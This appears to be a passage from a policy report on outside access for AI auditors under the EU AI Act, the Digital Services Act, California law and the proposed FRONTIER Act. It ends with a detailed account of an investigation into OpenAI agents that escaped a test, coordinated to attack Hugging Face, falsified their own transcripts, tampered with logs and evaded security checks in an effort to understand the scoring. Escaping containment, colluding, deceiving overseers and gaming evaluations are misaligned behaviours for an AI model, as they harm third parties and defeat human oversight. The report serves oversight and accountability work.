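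The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and prepare for them. Without these logs, however, it is harder for the developer to notice if someone misuses the access or steals the weights. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

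The Commission sets the deadline for access. A developer that wants more time must apply before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Under Annex VII, by contrast, the assessor has to justify deeper access. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

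The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and a strict ban might leave few candidates, since much of the expertise in testing these models is in organisations that developers have hired. The developer can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

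### The first requests

Articles 91 and 92 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the implementing rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

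OpenAI and Anthropic soon received further questions. In July 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient.

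In November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that the Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many AI incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

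As her last remark suggests, a written request for information can reduce the developer's advantage only if the developer has the information. If nobody at the company has noticed an incident, even a complete and honest answer will omit it, and an outsider would have to search the logs to find it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. As of early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson said. The Commission also seems to be preparing to test models itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments for the most advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

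It is unclear how far these powers cover unreleased models. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that specialists doubt the Act applies to the July incidents. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from development. If the Act is read as excluding unreleased models, the Commission could have employee-level access to a public model but none to a stronger one that the developer keeps for its own staff.

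Even with access, the Office may still depend on the developer's judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible. In an audit, the Office would then know what to ask about before it requested more access.

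### What the code of practice offers outside evaluators

The Commission will not test every model, so most outside evaluation depends on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Developers that sign the code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before release, as well as testing it themselves. They do not need the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

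Under the code, developers agree to give these evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, adequate access can include the model's activations and gradients, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets evaluators test the model apart from its filters. Developers also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

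After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can create tiers of access by admitting fewer people to the more sensitive versions and applying stricter security to those versions. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and it can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

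The developer still makes most of the important choices. It selects the evaluators, decides how many are adequate and judges which access a test needs. The code has no procedure for evaluators who think their access is too shallow, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to rule on requests for more. It also does not define "adequate", though Charnock and colleagues have since derived three levels of access from its wording.

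Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, but the Act is less clear. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not mention outside evaluators. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that its internal tests are enough, though it would have to satisfy the Commission that they are.

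To settle some of what the code leaves open, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts supported the proposal but raised questions and concerns, including about how to score financial independence.

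A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks, among other things, how an evaluator could expand the scope of an assessment after it has begun, who should resolve disputes about this, and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access a developer refused. A presumptive limit needs rules on these points, and the Commission is still collecting proposals for them.

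### Broad access for platform auditors

An earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives outside auditors much more access from the start. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering matters such as how the service assesses the risks of its recommendations.

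The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor doesn't have to try lesser methods first. Under more detailed rules the Commission adopted in 2023, the platform must also describe its internal controls and relevant algorithms to the auditor. This reduces knowledge asymmetry because the auditor begins with a description of the systems it might want to examine.

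If the auditor can't check something, its report must explain why. The platform must publish the report and can remove confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission receives the full text. So if a platform obstructs its auditor, the report records the gap, as it would in an audit of a company's accounts. Both kinds of audit also share a weakness, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, Article 37 bars firms that have recently sold the platform related services and forbids fees that depend on the result.

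According to the Omnibus, when an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one, supervisors should look first to the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. A chatbot that reached this size could therefore undergo annual audits with full access to relevant data, while evaluators of its underlying model had only the access that the developer considered adequate.

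### How a researcher gets a platform's internal data

Researchers get far less access by default. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them obtain a platform's internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against those risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that the data and time frame they request are necessary and proportionate.

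Suppose a Dutch university team wants to know whether a video app steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. It asks for six months of the app's recommendations to 50,000 anonymised teenage accounts. The app's European headquarters is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides on the request. The team can apply to that regulator directly or through the Dutch regulator, which gives a first opinion.

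The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act (supplementary rules) that took effect on 29 October 2025. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, so the team can see what exists before it applies. The regulator then has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The team must justify the six months and the 50,000 accounts. It might explain that a shorter period would miss the new year, when interest in dieting rises.

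The platform has 15 days after receiving a request to seek an amendment. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose an alternative that is sufficient for the research. A video app, for example, might object that the requested records reveal how its ranking formula works, and offer a list of each recommended video's topic without the ranking scores.

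The regulator has another 15 days to decide. The list would be enough to establish whether the app recommended more dieting videos to teenagers over time, but not why. If the team wanted to know why, the regulator should reject the alternative or ask for a better one. The delegated act also provides for mediation if the platform still disagrees.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the team waits about 20 weeks for a final request, and then waits again for the platform to deliver the data. That may be tolerable for a study of teenagers' habits, but it would be too slow for testing a model before release. The code of practice suggests 20 business days for such testing in most cases.

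Even an application filed on the first day did not need a decision until late February 2026. The Commission has acted faster on a separate part of Article 40, which gives researchers access to publicly visible platform data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over such access, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing it. These cases show that refusing access can be expensive, but they don't test the longer procedure for internal data, because requests for public data don't need a regulator's approval.

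### What it costs to exhaust other means first

The case for allowing access to the trained model only as a last resort is strongest when a leak of its weights would be disastrous, because many assessments can be completed without giving outsiders access to the weights. The rule also makes assessors work out what they are looking for first, which should make any later inspection shorter and easier to supervise.

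Who is harmed by delay depends on whether the system is already in use. A notified body examines a system before it goes on sale, so a company that prolongs the early steps loses revenue and may decide that opening the model costs less. A market surveillance authority examines a system that people are already using, so the company benefits from each additional test it can persuade the authority to try, while the public bears any risk. The
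 phrase "all other reasonable means" doesn't limit the number of tests, and someone can nearly always suggest another. An audit agreement could prevent this delay by listing the lesser methods in advance and setting a deadline for them.

Showing that a lesser method failed can also be difficult. If tests give an unclear result, as the medical chatbot's Spanish queries did, the auditor can cite the numbers. But a test that can't detect a fault gives a passing result whether or not the fault is there. The stadium software passed all 3,000 tests, so the company could argue that the tests had worked and the software was fine. The assessor would have to persuade the company, or someone reviewing the dispute, that the tests could not have found the backdoor.

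The assessor could check whether its 3,000 tests are sufficient without access to the original model's parameters. The company could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, without telling the assessor what triggers it, and the assessor could run the same tests on the copy. If the tests missed the backdoor, that would be good evidence that they were insufficient. If they found it, the case for seeing the parameters would be weaker, though a subtler backdoor might still escape detection. Preparing the copy would take the company some work, and the assessor would have to trust it to plant a realistic backdoor.

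A fixed order can also put the more sensitive material first. Annex VII gives access to the training data before the model's parameters, but the stadium company's data consists of photographs of real people, and OpenAI fought hard to keep its training data from the *New York Times*. For some questions, a supervised session with the model would expose less than access to the data would. The "appropriate to the objectives" test for general-purpose models suits these cases better, because the Commission can choose the access that fits the question.

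Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires researchers to show why they need the data, but not to prove that every other source has failed. If the platform objects to giving the data in the form requested, it has to propose an alternative that would answer the question. The platform knows what data it holds, so it is the one that has to look for a less intrusive method, and a regulator judges whether the substitute is good enough.

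## California's auditor laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's two laws on AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, mostly specify who may be an auditor, whereas the European rules specify what an assessor may see and when. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the US Congress has not passed, would give auditors of the largest developers a legal right of access to records, staff and systems.

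### Registration and credentials in California

One of the California laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody in the state may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A July version of the companion bill, SB 813, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final definition probably leaves out a firm that a developer hires only to test how well a model can hack.

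The independence rules apply to firms and individuals. An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under review. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the state's attorney general.

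SB 813 adds a voluntary class of auditor, the independent verification organization. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes these as bodies that have shown the agency their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. Each must report every year on matters such as its methods and funding.

Neither law requires a company to have an audit, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under a 2025 version, if a state-approved body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A developer would then have had little reason to let an auditor see more than certification required. Under the final wording, a court can presumably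 give less weight to an audit in which the auditor saw very little.

### What California leaves to the contract

Neither the official summary of SB 813 nor Mondaq's account of the two laws mentions a right of access to a model, its records or the people who built it. They also don't mention a default level of access, a requirement to show need, or anyone who would settle disputes over access. Because a company can decline to be audited, it can still negotiate access in the contract.

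The auditor's main protection is the report, which must describe the audit's limitations. It must also set out the audit's scope and results, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. If the developer of the medical chatbot refused to show its training data, the auditor would have to record any limitation this caused. A lawyer for an injured patient could then argue that the audit proved little, but only after obtaining the report.

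SB 813 also requires the agency to let companies reuse audits they commissioned to meet similar requirements, after a comparison to identify gaps. This saves money, but an audit based on narrow access could count toward both sets of requirements unless the comparison covers what the auditor saw as well as the topics it examined.

On September 18 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings several deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and open the register that year. By November 16, 2026, it must also consult national experts and recommend whether verification organizations should work on site at the developers of the most advanced models, and whether they should verify those developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

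An auditor inside the building would be more likely to learn which records exist, and so to ask for the right ones. However, the order only calls for an assessment of whether the idea is feasible and would work, and does not give anyone a right to enter.

### Two audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on richer companies. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

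| | Compliance audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who carries it out | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | An independent verification organization with a federal licence |
| What it examines | Whether the developer follows its own published safety framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
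| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What the developer must provide | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same, on request and without redactions |
| How the developer may protect secrets | Security protocols, such as on-site review and limits on notes and copying | "Reasonable" protocols that are "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets |

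The federal assessors have the same name as California's voluntary auditors but would need a separate licence. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Both clauses resemble a financial auditor's right to see everything relevant to the purpose of the audit. Neither clause caps the auditor's requests. Unlike a European notified body, the auditor does not have to try weaker methods before stronger ones.

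A developer and an assessor could still disagree about what is "reasonably necessary". Neither access clause mentions a model's weights or activations. The developer could argue that "systems" means an interface for sending queries, while an assessor looking for a backdoor could argue that the search requires white-box access. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license assessors and set minimum requirements for their work. Those requirements could list the kinds of access an assessment needs, or set default amounts of access.

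The security rules for the compliance audit put fewer limits on the developer. A developer could make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying, and the clause doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable. Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert similar terms, and the New Jersey court concluded that they did not allow a real inspection. An assessor would have stronger grounds to object, because the clause on assessors requires protocols to be narrowly tailored.

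Some descriptions of the bill make the access sound broader than it is. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says assessors would have access "at any time", but the bill requires only "timely access upon request". *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill would embed outside evaluators in AI companies. The introduced text requires continuing assessment but does not require anyone to work on site.

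### Settling a dispute over access

Suppose an assessor asks for three months of logs showing what a developer's AI agents did during testing, and the developer offers a two-page summary. The bill doesn't require the assessor to formally justify the request, and it doesn't specify which side must prove whether the logs are necessary. It also doesn't designate anyone to rule on the request while the assessment continues.

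An assessor that is refused access can respond first through its report, which must describe any material limit on its access and goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It can also refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million for each day of the violation and ask a court to order compliance. A federal judge would then decide whether the logs were reasonably necessary, perhaps long after the assessor needed them. The Attorney General could enforce a compliance auditor's right of access in the same way, but the bill does not provide for the auditor to refer a refusal or expressly require it to report one.

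A fixed maximum penalty matters less to a bigger company. The European Union's maximum daily penalty, 5% of average daily turnover, would exceed $1 million for any company that takes in more than $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year.

Licensing gives assessors a reason to insist on access. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Its lead partner must also certify that each report omits nothing material. An assessor that accepted the two-page summary would risk its business, but developers might hire someone else if it contested every refusal.

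The bill does provide a quick decision on disputed redactions. If a federal or participating state official thinks a developer has removed too much from the public version of an assessment, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days and may read the full report in private. Congress could apply the same procedure to disputes over what the assessor may see.

### Support, criticism and prospects

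OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks that giving outside testers access can't change a company's behaviour unless other tools back them up. The bill provides some of that support by requiring a very large developer to explain within 14 days how it will respond to an assessor's recommendations. Later regulations would specify when a developer must carry them out. If a model seemed to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend it for up to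 45 days on a preliminary finding, before any court ruled.

State law has been a main point of dispute over the FRONTIER Act. The July text would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers, which would probably prevent California from requiring them to admit on-site auditors. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

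The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House has not voted on it. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects any such law to be hard to enact. President Trump favours self-policing, and in September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits.

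### Incident reports as a reason to look further

An auditor can't ask for the records of an incident it doesn't know about. A duty to report incidents would help, but California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The law makes developers report only "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The models were in an evaluation when the breach began, even though the computers they broke into belonged to another company. In his order, Newsom asked for recommendations on extending the duty to cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

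Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved in the breach.

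The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for testing. The Act exempts evaluations only when a model deceives its own developer and the evaluation was designed to provoke that deception. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

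The Under Secretary could then order a new assessment of a very large developer, and the assessor would have the same right to records, staff and systems. This comes close to staged access, except that the incident justifies the closer look, so the assessor doesn't have to. But the audit provisions do not require developers to preserve logs that nobody has yet requested, so some evidence could be gone before the assessor arrives.

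The trigger also depends on the developer noticing the incident and admitting it. Employees may know more, and the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that it doesn't protect employees who do so, although an earlier draft did. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the related complaint that whistleblowers have no way to report violations of the Act itself. An engineer who knew about a memo like the one at the chatbot company could tell an assessor exactly what to ask for, but might be fired for it.

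## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had none of the legal rights that the FRONTIER Act would give an assessor. They worked under a private agreement, and OpenAI decided what they could see. OpenAI widened their access twice, each time after they reported that their evidence was incomplete. This was staged access in practice, though no rule required it, and the researchers published an unusually detailed account of it.

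In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About a week later, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

It then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under and what they found.

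### The terms

The agreement of July 29 limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records the researchers read came from July 7 or later.

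Everything else was out of scope, including the agents' use of similar message boards during training, which went back to May, and their breach of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The researchers also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, the outside researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They had to ask staff for data because they could not search the company's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

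The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a full investigation needs, which was much more than the researchers got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's view.

| What METR said a full investigation needs | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
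| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days in OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. As a result, the investigators couldn't put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would attack again or do something worse. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that an investigator with logs but no weights or training data can partly reconstruct an incident and suggest probable causes. Tracing the behaviour to particular training data requires deeper access.

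OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers' private version included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to print thirty word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. In a statement at the front of the published report, the researchers said OpenAI had not removed anything important that the text does not mention. They had no right to make such a statement in a separate review at OpenAI that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

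### Three visits

The researchers had planned to stay from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. The researchers asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received a copy of the whole board, with 1.2 million entries that made up over 70,000 messages and files.

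The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a list of further data that would settle this, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back to ask how it had built the existing sets.

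On their second visit, August 5 and 6, the researchers learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. That search could have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three of those. They reported on August 7 that they probably had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity and might be missing important events.

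The researchers' evidence was weaker than it looked. When OpenAI searched more carefully, it identified who wrote six of the fifteen messages. If the transcripts had covered half of all such messages, a result of six or fewer would occur about 30% of the time. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The researchers had been right, but OpenAI's larger sample was needed to establish that.

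OpenAI sent the researchers this result on August 12 and invited them back to see a fuller set of transcripts. They listed what they would need to verify that the set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to most of it. On August 15 and 16 they received almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had searched for every agent that used the main board during the test, whether or not it had joined the attack. The researchers sampled another 100 messages and identified a likely author for 99 of them. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for that week.

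The judge in *Schulte* refused the subscribers this kind of check. Wijk and colleagues could measure the gap because they could compare the transcripts with a nearly complete copy of the message board. An audit agreement could give auditors the same advantage by providing a full index of a developer's records at the start, even if it capped how many records they could open.

OpenAI decided every request, and the researchers had nobody to appeal to. Their main leverage was that they could publish the gaps in their evidence. This seems to have worked, since Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI arranged the third visit to address the limitations in their second draft. But OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny, and a developer under less scrutiny might have let the limitations stand. The extra visits brought more data, but the dates and the seven questions that limited the investigation stayed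 the same.

### What the fuller data changed

After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the researchers thought it was a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. While that agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

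The outside investigators also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, but they found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they saw were obvious, small-scale tests. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

Cotra told the New York Times, in the article republished by The Indian Express, that the team did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day in the offices. If the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned, its account of the incident would have been much less complete, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known what was missing.

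The investigation also changed the public explanation of the attack. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, in case it detected that they had cheated. The media had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat by stealing answers, but the agents could already produce the answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classed learning about the scoring as the primary motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail.

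### What the investigators could not establish

The most serious gap is that the date limit kept the researchers from fully testing the records they did have. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough control of the system that stored it to edit or delete messages fairly easily. The researchers thought it unlikely that this had materially changed their copy, but they could not check because the transcripts from those last days fell outside the agreed dates.

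An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from one another. The investigators could not pursue this lead because training was out of scope. They also could not say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

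The researchers ran out of time for some questions within the scope. They used AI to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but could not read much of the resulting analysis for three of them before leaving. These three included how the agents organised their teams and how they evaded automated security checks.

### Depending on OpenAI's staff and its model

Staff explanations reduced the knowledge gap, but the researchers could verify only some of them. They traced messages to test how complete the transcripts were, but did not carefully check OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents had exchanged through the same internal system. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but relied on the company's assurance that they had not been.

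Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. But the company was still investigating the incident, so its staff could not point the outside investigators to everything that mattered. A developer in an ordinary audit usually knows what records exist and what they mean, but OpenAI was still learning both, which made a list of permitted questions drawn up on the first day especially risky.

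The researchers also depended on AI to read the data. Models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Three people reading 14 hours a day for six days would get through about five million tokens, perhaps a single long transcript. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

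The researchers therefore needed access to computing power as well as the logs. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Its cybersecurity filters also interfered with the analysis until the company supplied a version of the model without them. Under an agreement that promised the logs but did not cover filters or processing limits, an auditor could have been unable to read most of them.

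The AI agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, an agent under study had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the summary might have made the act sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

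GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company might not have shared GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process its logs. The researchers thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but no team could have covered this much material by hand in six days.

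### Calls for powers like those of air-accident investigators

Critics objected mostly to OpenAI's control over the terms. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but the outside researchers did not see it before publication, and checking it was not part of their work.

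In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the concern that OpenAI had limited an independent audit by allowing data on only a single week. That is close to what happened in practice, although the agreed period was 18 days. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that the terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash in a few days after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is fair about the time but overstates the loss of evidence, since OpenAI said it had locked the main model away, not deleted it, and it provided most of the relevant transcripts.

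Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, called for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The board can subpoena evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An AI equivalent would have similar powers and could bring in groups like METR. To protect developers, the law would define what triggers an investigation, limit it to the incident, and safeguard certain confidential information.

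Under such a law, OpenAI could not have refused access to the internal model or the later transcripts by leaving them out of an agreement. But limiting an investigation to "the incident" would leave its scope unclear. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as the incident, while Shlegeris thought the break-in at OpenAI mattered more. The law would need to let the investigators decide the scope, or at least let them extend the dates it covers when evidence pointed beyond them.

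A duty to preserve evidence would also help investigators of AI incidents less than it helps investigators of aircraft accidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some of the most direct evidence, such as a model's activations, exists only briefly and that companies rarely store it. Investigators would also need to learn of an incident promptly, which depends on the reporting laws that Congress and California are still debating.

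Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument that trade secrets rule out such access. She pointed out in the same Indian Express article that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

### How METR defended its approach

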